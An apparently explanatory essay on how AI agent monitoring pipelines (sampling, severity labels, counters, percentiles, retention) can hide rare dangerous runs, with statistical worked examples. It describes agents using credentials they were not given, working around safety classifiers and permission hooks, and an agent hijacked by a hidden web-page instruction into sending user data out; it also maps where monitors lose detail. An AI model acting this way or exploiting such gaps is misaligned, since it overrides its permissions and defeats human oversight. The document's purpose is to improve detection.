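# How aggregation in AI monitoring can hide rare dangerous events

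## What agent monitoring records and where detail is discarded

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, calling other software or browsing the web. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. An agent run is one execution of an agent on a task, from first instruction to last action. A step is one action within a run, such as a tool call and its result. Companies now run so many agents that their staff cannot read everything the agents do. They rely instead on monitors, programs (often AI models) that read runs and score or flag them, and on statistics built from the monitors' findings.

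Monitoring systems produce those statistics from the full record by aggregation, which means any operation that replaces individual records with fewer or coarser ones, including sampling, labelling, averaging and summarising. Aggregation works well for common things, such as how often agents fail or how long they take, but badly for events that are both rare and serious, because a handful of runs barely changes an average and a sample can easily miss them. The problem predates AI agents. Engineers who monitor networks and large software systems have long reduced the detail in their records for the same reasons, and much of the tooling for agents comes from them.

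### Rare dangerous events

A rare dangerous event is an action, or a short series of actions, that could do serious harm and occurs in very few runs.

A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals or uses means its operators do not want, might use a credential (a password, key or token that opens a system) that nobody gave it. For example, a company might ask a coding agent to repair a failed software release when the agent's own account has no permission to restart the server involved. The agent searches the project's files, finds an administrator's token that an employee left there months ago, and uses it to restart the server. The release then succeeds. Real agents have done similar things. The Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group, describes an agent that found a token in a file it had searched on its own initiative. The token allowed any operation, including destructive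 ones, because the platform did not offer tokens with narrower permissions. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a GitHub access token that was not its own and, in another case, a Slack token from its environment.

The other example is an agent hijacked by instructions hidden in a web page. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, as an attack that puts malicious instructions into data an agent may take in, such as emails, websites and code repositories. In this example, a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices. One of the pages contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to send the user's booking history to an outside server. The agent sends the history, then returns an accurate price comparison.

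The worked examples all use one imaginary fleet of agents. It makes 1 million runs a day of 50 steps each, or 50 million steps a day. Ten of the 7 million runs each week are dangerous, but the fleet's operator does not know that number. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple and are not an estimate of how often real agents misbehave.

### From raw steps to deletion

Suppose the credential run is one of the ten, and that the monitoring works about as its designers intended. The record of the run shrinks like this:

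| Stage | What remains of the credential run |
|---|---|
| Raw steps | Fifty actions with their inputs and results, among them the file with the token and the request that used it |
| Transcript | The same actions as text, with the agent's messages and, where available, its written reasoning |
| Monitor's score | One number, for instance 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Severity label | One word, "medium" |
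| Counter | An increase of one in the day's medium findings |
| Dashboard | A line for medium findings, about as high as last week's |
| After deletion | The line |

The transcript is the full record of a run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide it into what the agent received before it started (instructions, tools and settings); the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results; and the final submission with its grade. They consider the written reasoning especially valuable because it often shows what the agent intends before the agent acts.

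Many operators record less than that. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for AI software, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recommend against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default. They recommend recording a tool's name, but make recording its arguments and result opt-in. Under those defaults, the record of the step in which the agent used the administrator's token contains the name of a tool and no error. It doesn't show which token the agent used or on which server.

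Storage cost, regulation, and the need for separate access rules for operational data and user data are good reasons for this default. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under its own access controls, and keeping a reference to it in the main record. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a paper on coding agents, reports that transcripts on a developer's machine hold source code, file paths and prompts that may include credentials. A complete transcript of the credential run would therefore contain the administrator's token, and every copy would be another place to steal it from.

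Even richer records tend to lack the details needed in this example. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly retain inputs, outputs and timing, while fewer retain the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. A request made with a borrowed token can look exactly like one made with the agent's own, so a reader has to know what the agent had permission to do to tell them apart. They also found that logs cover activity inside one agent better than the connections between agents and outside systems, so the transcript may include the server's reply but not what happened on the server afterwards.

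Alongside the transcript there is often a trace, which in software operations means the linked record of everything one request caused across a system. Operators with many traces keep only some. Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when the request or run begins, and tail sampling decides after it ends. "Tail" here means the end of the run. In statistics it means the few values far from the ordinary ones, which is where rare dangerous events belong, so tail sampling does not necessarily keep them. A sample configuration in OpenTelemetry's guide to tail sampling keeps every trace with an error and a random 25% of the others. The credential run has no error, so its trace would have only a 25% chance of being kept.

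Organizations discard much of this detail because of cost. Dubie (2026), in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*, reports a survey by Cisco's Splunk in which 57% of organizations spent more on monitoring than on the infrastructure they monitored. Splunk sells monitoring software, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the complaint is common. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), a post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the industry body behind OpenTelemetry, also describes coding agents' monitoring data as costly to store and hard to make sense of.

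The monitor comes next, and three quantities describe its performance. Coverage is the share of all runs it reads, the hit rate is the share of truly dangerous runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. When a monitor reduces fifty steps to a score, the operator loses the order of events, which step raised suspicion and why, unless the monitor also stores an explanation. The operator accepts this loss because reading runs takes substantial resources. OpenAI applies misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in the external deployment of its model GPT-6 Astra, and acknowledges that this takes significant compute.

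Human review is even more limited. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for people who evaluate models, says that reading every transcript is impractical for large datasets. It suggests reading a sample, and sometimes only the start and end of each transcript in order to cover more of them. That could miss the theft in the credential run, which happens in the middle. The guide also suggests picking out transcripts with error messages, or successful runs with suspiciously few steps. Looking for short runs might catch an agent that used someone else's token to save steps, but not one that first spent forty steps searching through files.

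A severity label shows how serious a finding is. It helps people decide what to open first, because "medium" is quicker to sort than a paragraph. Each label covers many different behaviours, and in ordinary software logging it can also determine whether a record is kept. *Optimising OpenTelemetry Pipelines to Cut Observability Costs and Data Noise*, from the monitoring software vendor SigNoz, includes a filter that drops every record labelled DEBUG or INFO, with a warning to think about the situation first. Software typically logs a successful, authorized request as INFO. A request made with a valid stolen token looks the same to the server, so it would typically be logged as INFO too, and this filter would drop the record.

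The counter then drops the identity of the run. CNCF (2026) defines a trace as a record of one transaction through a system, a log as a timestamped text record, and a metric as a quantity tracked over time. A counter is a metric. It takes little storage, so it can be kept for years, and it contains no personal data. For example, Anthropic's internal monitoring found its model Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks and, very rarely, launching subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). Anthropic described the behaviour alongside the rate. From the rate alone, a reader could not tell what the model did, or how many times it did so without knowing the total number of monitored completions.

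Some monitoring designs hide individuals on purpose. *Tracing the Messy Middle* proposes that managers see only aggregates, over groups large enough that no figure can be traced to one developer. This is a sensible protection against workplace surveillance, but it also prevents managers from tracing a figure to a single run by one developer's agent.

Dashboards turn counters into trends, averages and comparisons for people with little time. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. That comparison helps people choose between models, but it doesn't describe the worst flag for either one.

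An investigator can undo most of the reduction by going back to a stored transcript, until the operator deletes it. The retention period is how long an operator keeps a record before deleting it. Cost and privacy both favor a shorter period, and *Tracing the Messy Middle* recommends limits on keeping raw transcripts. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring of Claude Fable 5, according to the newsletter Natural20, which considered the requirement unusual enough to report. If records are deleted after 30 days and someone first suspects the credential run on day 31, only the counters remain.

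### Why a dangerous run can end in "success"

A status field records whether an operation finished or whether the agent reached its goal, but little about how the agent did it. OpenTelemetry's conventions call for an error type only if the operation ended in an error. A server that receives a valid token returns no error, however the agent obtained the token. If the agent used that token to publish a release the company wanted, the task-level check passes too.

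In the hijacking example, the user has no better view of what happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian et al., 2026) points out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, and that an attack can succeed without leaving a clue there. In this example, the response gives the correct hotel prices and shows no sign of the hijacking.

Benchmark tests suggest that agents often behave improperly in runs recorded as successes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had three models act as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, in a benchmark that scores whether the task came out right. They checked the runs for broken policies, invented facts, claims of actions the agent had not taken, and similar faults. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. This range should not be read as a rate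 of danger, because a language model did the judging, the benchmark had flaws that the paper documents, and misquoting a refund policy is much less serious than stealing a credential. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports even milder violations. A checking tool found that in 128 of 140 runs by Claude models, the agent broke the rules by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, and the benchmark's scoring did not penalize this. Still, both results show that a success status gives little assurance about the steps the agent took.

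A mark of "failure" also omits how the agent failed. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a codebase.

In the credential example, an agent that respected its permissions would have stopped, reported that it could not restart the server, and ended with a failure. The other agent succeeded because it took the token. An operator who keeps only failed runs would therefore store the transcript of the agent that respected its permissions and discard the transcript of the one that took the token.

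### Three ways an event goes unseen

This section counts an event as never recorded if the log lacks the detail that made it dangerous, even if the log captured other parts of the event. For example, a log may show that an agent called a tool but omit the token that would reveal a theft. Such details are lost when default settings omit tool arguments, when the log leaves out permissions, or when head sampling decides at the start of a run not to record it.

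An event was recorded and then reduced away if a record once contained the dangerous detail and a later process removed it. This can happen through tail sampling, filtering by severity label, replacing a record with a summary, or deleting records when their retention period ends.

Monitoring can keep the details of an event without anyone acting on them. Perhaps no monitor checked the transcript, or one did and gave it a low score. Perhaps a monitor flagged it, but the flag sat in a queue or a tired analyst closed it.

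A case's category depends on what an investigator with full access, who knows what to look for, would find. If they would find the event itself, it was kept but not acted on. If they would find only a count or label from what was once a fuller record, it was reduced away. The category can change over time. With a 30-day retention period, an event in an unread transcript is kept but not acted on at day 29, and reduced away by day 31, when the transcript has been deleted.

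The three problems also need different remedies. Hiring more analysts won't uncover an event that the software never logged, and storing records for longer won't help if nobody opens the alert. Investigators can find an event months later if its record was kept, and publish an account of it, but an event that nobody recorded usually comes to light only through damage elsewhere, if at all. Known cases will therefore over-represent events whose records were kept, so a short list of never-recorded events is weak evidence that there were few.

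## How averages, percentiles and broad labels hide a severe event

Suppose the imaginary fleet's monitor does better than it did on the credential run, which it scored at 0.6 out of 1. It now scores every run from 0 to 100, and it gives all ten of the week's dangerous runs a 95. The other 6,999,990 runs average 2. The monitor has performed very well, but someone who sees only the week's statistics may still not know that there were any dangerous runs.

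### Means and percentiles

Each dangerous run scores 93 points more than the average run, so the ten together add 930 points to the week's total. Spread over 7 million runs, that raises the mean by about 0.00013. A dashboard that rounds to two decimal places shows 2.00 with or without them. More decimal places wouldn't help, because the mean also varies by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 5 points, the weekly mean varies by about 5/√7,000,000, or 0.0019, which is fourteen times the effect of the ten runs. Raising the mean by 0.01 would take about 750 runs scoring 95.

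Even a high percentile can miss a few severe events. The 99.9th percentile is the score that 99.9% of runs do not exceed. With 7 million runs, the top 0.1% is 7,000 runs. Ten more runs at the top only move the percentile from the score of roughly the 7,000th-highest run to that of roughly the 6,990th, and those two scores are probably the same. About 7,000 runs would have to score 95 or higher for the percentile to reach 95. The 99.9999th percentile would work, since only seven runs lie above it, but a list of the highest-scoring runs would work just as well.

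Percentiles ignore lone outliers by design. In *Statistics for Engineers*, a guide for people who run IT systems, Hartmann wants a summary that a single faulty measurement cannot change. Hartmann therefore prefers a promise that 80% of requests will finish within 3 milliseconds to a promise that the mean response time will stay under 3 milliseconds, because one very slow request can break only the promise about the mean. This makes sense for response times, but with a stolen credential, the lone outlier is what the operator most needs to know about. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that averages mostly reflect frequent, easy cases.

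### Separate machines and long time windows

A large fleet runs on many machines, and each may compute its own statistics before a central system combines them. The central system can combine counts and sums exactly, but it can't calculate an exact overall percentile from the machines' separate percentiles.

For example, machine A handles 900,000 runs a day and machine B handles 100,000. On machine A, 2% of runs score 10 and the rest score 2, so its 99th percentile is 10. On machine B, 5% of runs score 90 and the rest score 2, so its 99th percentile is 90. The average of the two percentiles is 50, but the true 99th percentile of all the runs together is 10, because the top 1% is 10,000 runs, of which 5,000 scored 90 and 5,000 scored 10.

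If 15% of machine B's runs now score 90, its own 99th percentile is still 90 and machine A's is still 10. But those 15,000 runs more than fill the top 1% of all runs, so the combined 99th percentile is now 90. The machines report the same two percentiles in both cases, yet the combined percentiles are very different, so the fleet's percentile can't be calculated from theirs. According to *Histograms and summaries*, in the documentation of the widely used open-source monitoring system Prometheus, averaging such figures gives "statistically nonsensical values". Averaging 24 hourly percentiles to get a daily one is the same mistake.

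Time windows cause a different problem. Suppose all ten dangerous runs happen within one minute, perhaps because ten agents read the same malicious web page. The longer the window, the less the mean shows of them:

| Window | Runs in the window | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 694 | 3.34 |
| 1 hour | about 41,700 | 2.02 |
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | 2.0009 |
| 1 week | 7,000,000 | 2.00013 |

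The mean is two-thirds above normal in the one-minute window, but in the hourly figure the rise is already about the size of ordinary chance variation. Hartmann calls this shrinkage "spike erosion" and gives an example in which a spike falls from 0.8 to 0.35 when someone zooms out on a graph. A month has more than 40,000 minutes, more than a screen has pixels across, so the software averages neighbouring minutes before drawing the line. The spike can therefore disappear from an operator's screen even though the minute-by-minute data still exists.

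Short windows help only when the runs come in bursts. If the ten runs fall in ten different minutes, each raises the mean for its minute by 0.13, which is less than the usual 0.19 variation in one-minute means.

Combining several statistics doesn't necessarily fix this. Brooker (2017) imagines a computer that is fully busy for one second of every minute and idle for the other 59. Measured every second, its mean use is 1.7%, its median is 0% and its 99th percentile is 100%. All three figures are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the machine is busy for one second a minute.

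### Labels and the data processing inequality

Many different transcripts can receive the same label, so a reader who sees only the label can't tell which transcript it came from.

Suppose the monitors label 1,000 runs a day as "policy violation". At first, one of these is as serious as a stolen credential, and the other 999 are minor, such as misquoting a refund policy. Some months later, ten of the day's 1,000 are severe, many more than the fleet's usual ten a week, and 990 are mild. The daily count is still 1,000. OpenAI has published a chart with much the same pattern, in which frequency stays flat while severity rises.

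The counter would hide the increase even if the totals didn't match exactly. If the mild violations had stayed at 999, the counter would have gone from 1,000 to 1,009, but a daily count of around 1,000 independent events typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000). A separate counter for severe violations would have gone from 1 to 10. If the true average were still one a day, a count of ten or more would occur by chance on about one day in nine million.

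Averaging severity doesn't help much either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) assigns weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to violations of low, medium and high severity. If all the mild violations in the example count as low, the tenfold rise in severe ones increases the mean from 0.251 to 0.258.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would obscure. To get a separate safety score, they multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of the violations that occur, then subtract the result from 1. This score can still hide severe violations, since an agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99. The researchers also report probability and average severity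 separately and chart violations by severity level, which could let a reader tell these agents apart.

Information theory gives an exact statement of what a label can lose. Let X be the fact of interest, such as whether a run was severe, let Y be the transcript, and let Z be a label that a monitor computes from the transcript. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

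I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand, measured in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. The data processing inequality applies whenever Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z:

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

Processing a record can preserve or lose information about what happened, but it cannot add any. Xie writes in lecture notes, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

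Tulsiani (2025) proves the inequality for labels in *Information and Coding Theory*. The label Z can be computed from the transcript Y, so seeing both leaves the same uncertainty about X as seeing the transcript alone: H(X | Y) = H(X | Y, Z). Removing the transcript and keeping only the label cannot reduce that uncertainty, so H(X | Y, Z) ≤ H(X | Z). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so the label contains no more information about X than the transcript does.

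Ten of the 1,000 labelled runs are severe, so the uncertainty about whether a given run is severe is 0.081 bits. The label "policy violation" doesn't reduce that uncertainty because every run in the group has it, whereas a transcript that shows whether the run was severe removes it entirely.

Some labels keep all the relevant information. Tulsiani calls such a summary a sufficient statistic. For example, the number of heads is as useful as the full sequence of tosses for estimating how biased a coin is. A perfectly accurate label of "severe" or "not severe" would be sufficient for counting severe runs, but not for finding out which credential an agent took.

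The inequality also assumes that the monitor makes the label from the transcript alone. If the monitor checks a separate list of permissions, the label can contain information that the transcript doesn't. The inequality describes what a reader could infer with unlimited time. An analyst with only an hour may well learn more from 1,000 labels than from the few transcripts they could read in that time.

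Mutual information, in bits, is also a poor way to measure danger because it is an average over runs. If ten runs in 7 million are dangerous, knowing exactly which ones provides only about 0.00003 bits per run. A compression method could lose all of that information and still look almost perfect by this measure.

### When the mix of tasks changes

A rate can mislead even if every count behind it is right. Suppose the fleet does only two kinds of work, and that these are its figures for one day in January and one day in June:

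| Kind of task | Violations in January | Violations in June |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 400 of 800,000 runs (0.05%) | 570 of 950,000 runs (0.06%) |
| Server administration | 600 of 200,000 runs (0.30%) | 180 of 50,000 runs (0.36%) |
| All tasks | 1,000 of 1,000,000 runs (0.100%) | 750 of 1,000,000 runs (0.075%) |

The agents' violation rate rose by a fifth on both kinds of task, but the overall rate fell by a quarter because text editing, where violations are rarer, grew from 80% to 95% of the work.

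This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives a medical example in which treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often when men and women are counted separately.

Which row to use depends on the decision. The company had 250 fewer violations a day, which is an improvement if they were all equally harmful. For someone deciding whether to give the agents more access to servers, the relevant figure is the 0.36%. Splitting the data further can leave too few violations for a useful comparison. If the operator divided June's 50,000 server runs among 1,000 customers, each customer would have 50 runs and, on average, 0.18 of a violation.

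### What aggregates reveal

Some dangers are visible only in aggregates. Suppose agents send 20 customer records to the same outside address in each of 5,000 runs. Twenty records might be normal for a support task, and someone reading any one transcript would have no reason to object. A running total for each destination would show 100,000 records going to one address.

The averaging that hid ten terrible runs can also reveal slow, widespread drift. If the fleet's mean risk score rises from 2.00 to 2.05, nobody will notice by reading transcripts whose scores typically vary by 5 points. But the mean of a day's million runs varies by only about 0.005, so the rise is ten times the noise. Brooker is critical of descriptive statistics in general but still warns against concluding that averages are useless. Multiplying a mean by the count also gives the total, which can't be calculated from a percentile.

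A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to catch small changes that last. Each day it takes the distance of the day's count above normal, measured in standard deviations (y), subtracts a small allowance (k), and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + y − k)

The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the size of the change the operator wants to catch quickly. For a change of one standard deviation, it uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

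Suppose agents normally open files unrelated to their task in 500 runs a day, with a standard deviation of 20. After a software update the daily count rises by a little over one standard deviation:

| Day | Count | y | y − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 515 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 530 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 510 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 525 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 535 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
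| 6 | 520 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 530 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 525 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 5.50 |

A simple alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only if a day's count exceeded 560, and no day comes close. The CUSUM passes 5 on the eighth day.

The same chapter compares how many observations the two methods need, on average, to detect a lasting shift. For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM needs 10.4 observations and the simple alarm 43.9. For half a standard deviation, they need 38 and 155. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, averaging one every 465 observations compared with one every 370 for the simple alarm. It is slightly slower to detect large shifts, needing 2.6 observations compared with 2.0 at three standard deviations, so people often run both.

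These figures assume that the operator knows the normal mean and spread and that the data follow a bell curve. Agent activity changes with the day of the week and every new release, so real performance would probably be worse. An operator who recalculates the baseline every week from recent data may also absorb a slow drift into it and never see the drift.

A CUSUM also can't compensate for a statistic that barely responds to severe events. Ten runs scoring 95 raise the weekly mean by 0.07 of its standard deviation, far less than the smallest shift in the chapter's comparison. The test would be much more useful on a separate count of severe findings.

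### Statistics that keep extremes visible

The simplest such statistic is the maximum. Each machine stores one number, and the largest of these is always the fleet's maximum, so merging the machines' results doesn't distort it. But the maximum is the same whether one run scored 95 or ten did, and, as Hartmann points out, graphs of maxima lose information about typical values. False alarms can also make it useless. If the monitor wrongly gives a 99 to one harmless run in a million, about seven such runs occur each week. The weekly maximum is then 99 almost every week, whether or not the ten dangerous runs at 95 occurred.

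Separate counts for each severity level avoid that problem and add up correctly across machines and hours. They would have shown the rise from 1 severe violation a day to 10. However, they depend heavily on the labeller. If it wrongly marks one harmless run in 10,000 as severe, that adds 100 false alarms a day, and the severe count rises from about 101 to 110, which is within normal variation. If it marks the credential run "medium", as in the original example, the severe count doesn't change.

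A distribution sketch is a compact, approximate record of the values in a dataset. Masson, Rim and Lee (2019), in *DDSketch*, describe one that the monitoring company Datadog uses. It divides the range of possible values into buckets and stores only the count in each. The buckets get wider as the values get larger, so any percentile it returns is within a chosen percentage of the true value. At 1% accuracy, a score of 95 goes into a bucket that runs from about 93.7 to 95.6, and the ten dangerous runs add ten to that bucket's count. All machines use the same boundaries, so a central system can merge their sketches by adding the counts. If there are too many buckets, the sketch combines the lowest ones, which suits risk scores because precision matters most at the high end.

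Other sketches give weaker guarantees at the extremes. Many ensure only that a value's position in the ranking will be roughly right. In Masson and colleagues' example of 2 million web requests, a permitted error of half a percentage point in rank means the reported 99th percentile could be anywhere from 2 to 20 seconds. Over a week of the fleet's runs, the same permitted error amounts to 35,000 places in the ranking.

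*Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors* (2025) discusses sketches whose maximum error shrinks towards one end of the ranking. The estimated position of the value ranked R can be off by at most ε × R places. If ranks are counted from the top and ε = 0.01, the tenth-highest run can be off by at most a tenth of a place, so its position must be exact. Operators may not have this guarantee, because practitioners often choose sketches that lack it but perform better in practice, according to *SplineSketch* (2025).

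Even a good sketch doesn't record which runs produced the scores or the order of the runs within the time window. Brooker (2021) notes that histograms, which also count values in buckets, lose the order too. A dashboard that displays only the 99.9th percentile hides the rest of what the sketch recorded. Operators can fix part of this with little effort by storing the identifiers of the highest-scoring runs next to the statistic, so that someone can open the transcripts while they still exist. That wouldn't help with a dangerous run that the monitor scored at 60, along with thousands of harmless ones.

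### What the arithmetic leaves open

None of this shows how often real pipelines lose dangerous events. A weekly mean can't reveal ten dangerous runs in 7 million, but a company that sends an alert for every run scoring above 90 doesn't rely on the mean to find them. The loss depends on whether operators act on individual scores before averaging them, how they choose their labels, and whether they still have the transcripts when a count looks odd. It also depends on how often monitors give dangerous runs high scores. The data processing inequality rules out a gain in information but doesn't give the size of the loss.

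## The chance that a sample contains a rare event

An average can hide a dangerous run that a monitor has already scored. If the operator reads or stores only a sample of runs, the monitor may never score the dangerous run. The chance of this depends on the sampling rate, the number of dangerous runs, and whether the operator samples steps, runs or whole sessions.

### Catching one run or all of them

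Suppose the operator keeps each run with probability p and decides about each run independently. The sample misses any given dangerous run with probability 1 − p, and misses all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. It therefore contains at least one with probability

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To contain all k, the sample has to keep each of them, which has probability p^k. For the fleet's ten dangerous runs a week, the two formulas give:

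| Sampling rate | Chance of at least one | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 26% | 95% | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 99.5% | almost 100% | 95% |

An operator who only wants to learn that the problem exists can therefore discard about three-quarters of the runs. Finding every case, perhaps to notify each affected customer, requires keeping practically all of them.

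Sampling for longer helps with the easier goal of catching at least one dangerous run. If ten dangerous runs occur every week, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of catching at least one within about 30 weeks. That may be soon enough for a recurring behavior that does a little harm each time, but not for a theft of customer data.

A monitor can also miss a dangerous run that is in the sample. If it reads 10% of runs and flags 90% of the dangerous ones it reads, each dangerous run has a 9% chance of being flagged. The chance of flagging at least one of the week's ten dangerous runs is then 61%, compared with a 65% chance that the sample contains one. The chance of a flag is lower still if the ten runs resemble one another, because a monitor that misses one will probably miss the others for the same reason.

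### When a sample contains nothing dangerous

Now suppose the operator picks 10,000 of one day's million runs at random, reads them, and finds none dangerous. If the true share of dangerous runs is q, a sample of n runs contains none with probability (1 − q)^n. The largest q that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time solves

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

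q ≈ 3/n

This formula is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. They credit it to Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30.

For 10,000 runs the limit is 0.03%, so the fleet could still have about 300 dangerous runs a day. It actually has about 1.4. A clean sample does little to distinguish between these rates or any in between: it would occur 99% of the time at 1.4 dangerous runs a day, 61% of the time at 50, and 5% of the time at 300. To lower the limit to ten a week, the operator would have to read 2.1 million runs and find nothing. These limits also assume that the reader recognises every dangerous run. If the reader recognises only half, the limit for 10,000 runs doubles to 600 a day.

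The 300 is a pessimistic limit and shouldn't be used as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose the fleet does ten kinds of task, each with 100,000 runs a day, and the operator reads 1,000 runs of each kind and finds nothing dangerous. Applying the rule to each kind separately gives a limit of 300 dangerous runs per kind, or 3,000 in total, while applying it once to all 10,000 runs gives a total limit of only 300.

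*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also objects that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions later. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which combines the clean sample with other evidence, such as results from similar systems. That seems right when good outside evidence exists. For a new kind of agent there may be very little, and the answer then depends heavily on the analyst's initial assumptions.

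### Estimating a rate and catching an event

A small sample can measure the rate of common events precisely. If agents fail at 5% of their tasks, a random sample of 10,000 runs will usually give an estimate between 4.6% and 5.4%. The estimate would be about as precise if the fleet grew from 1 million to 100 million runs a day and the sample stayed the same size.

If an operator keeps reading 10,000 runs a day while the fleet grows from 1 million to 100 million daily runs, the chance of catching one particular run falls from 1% to 0.01%, because it depends on the share of runs in the sample. The operator's charts will stay steady and accurate even as the chance of seeing any specific theft shrinks.

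Measuring the rate of something very rare is harder than catching one case of it. The relative error of a count is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so an estimate that is typically within 10% needs about 100 observed events. At ten events a week, that would take ten weeks of reading every run and recognising every dangerous one.

### Steps, runs and sessions

The formulas so far apply to sampling whole runs. Some systems sample individual steps instead, which can be far worse for the same amount of storage.

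Suppose a reader could recognise the credential theft only by seeing four steps together: the server refuses the agent's own account, the agent searches the files, it opens the file that holds the token, and it uses the token in a request. If the operator keeps each step independently with probability 10%, the chance of keeping all four is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. If the operator instead keeps 10% of runs whole, the chance is 1 in 10. Both methods store the same number of steps on average. Step sampling keeps at least one of the four steps about a third of the time, but a file search on its own looks like ordinary work.

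Attackers can deliberately spread harm across several requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on conversations in which a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, none of which would achieve the goal alone. A 10% sample of individual requests would have a one in 10 million chance of including all the requests in a seven-request attack. A sample of a short stretch of consecutive messages could also miss part of an attack. In one of the paper's transcripts, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it emails the stolen passwords to the attacker. A user could also defeat the sampling of whole runs by making each request in a separate run, and the operator would then have to sample by user account.

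Larger units have a drawback when dangerous runs cluster. Ten dangerous runs might all belong to one session, or to one group of agents that share instructions. If the operator samples runs independently, the chance of catching at least one is still 65%. If the operator samples sessions, it depends on how the runs are grouped:

| Where the ten dangerous runs occur | At least one caught, 10% of runs | At least one caught, 10% of sessions | All ten caught, 10% of sessions |
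|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sessions, one in each | 65% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two sessions, five in each | 65% | 19% | 1% |
| One session | 65% | 10% | 10% |

Sampling whole sessions is more likely to miss a cluster of related runs than sampling runs individually, but when it catches one run it also keeps the others needed to understand it. Keeping one hour of logs in every ten has the same effect on events that cluster in time.

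The rule of three also gives a looser limit when runs are clustered. Suppose the 10,000 clean runs came from only 100 sessions of 100 runs each, and that agents in a session tend to behave alike. In the extreme case, where either all the runs in a session are dangerous or none are, the operator has only 100 independent observations. The upper limit is then 3% of runs, or 30,000 dangerous runs a day instead of 300.

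### Sampling risky runs more heavily

An operator who has some idea which runs are more likely to be dangerous can sample those runs at a higher rate. Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Importance sampling, as used here, gives each run its own probability of selection, usually based on a risk score. Both methods deliberately over-represent some runs, and the operator can correct for this by weighting each sampled run by one divided by its probability of selection.

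For example, suppose 70,000 of the week's 7 million runs use a credential or send data to a new outside address, and eight of the ten dangerous runs are among them. The operator can afford to read 70,000 runs and divides the reading equally:

| Group | Runs | Dangerous runs | Runs read | Sampling rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 70,000 | 8 | 35,000 | 50% | 2 |
| Other | 6,930,000 | 2 | 35,000 | 0.505% | 198 |

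A plain 1% sample also contains about 70,000 runs and has a 9.6% chance of including at least one dangerous run. The stratified sample has a chance of 1 − 0.5^8 × 0.99495^2, or 99.6%.

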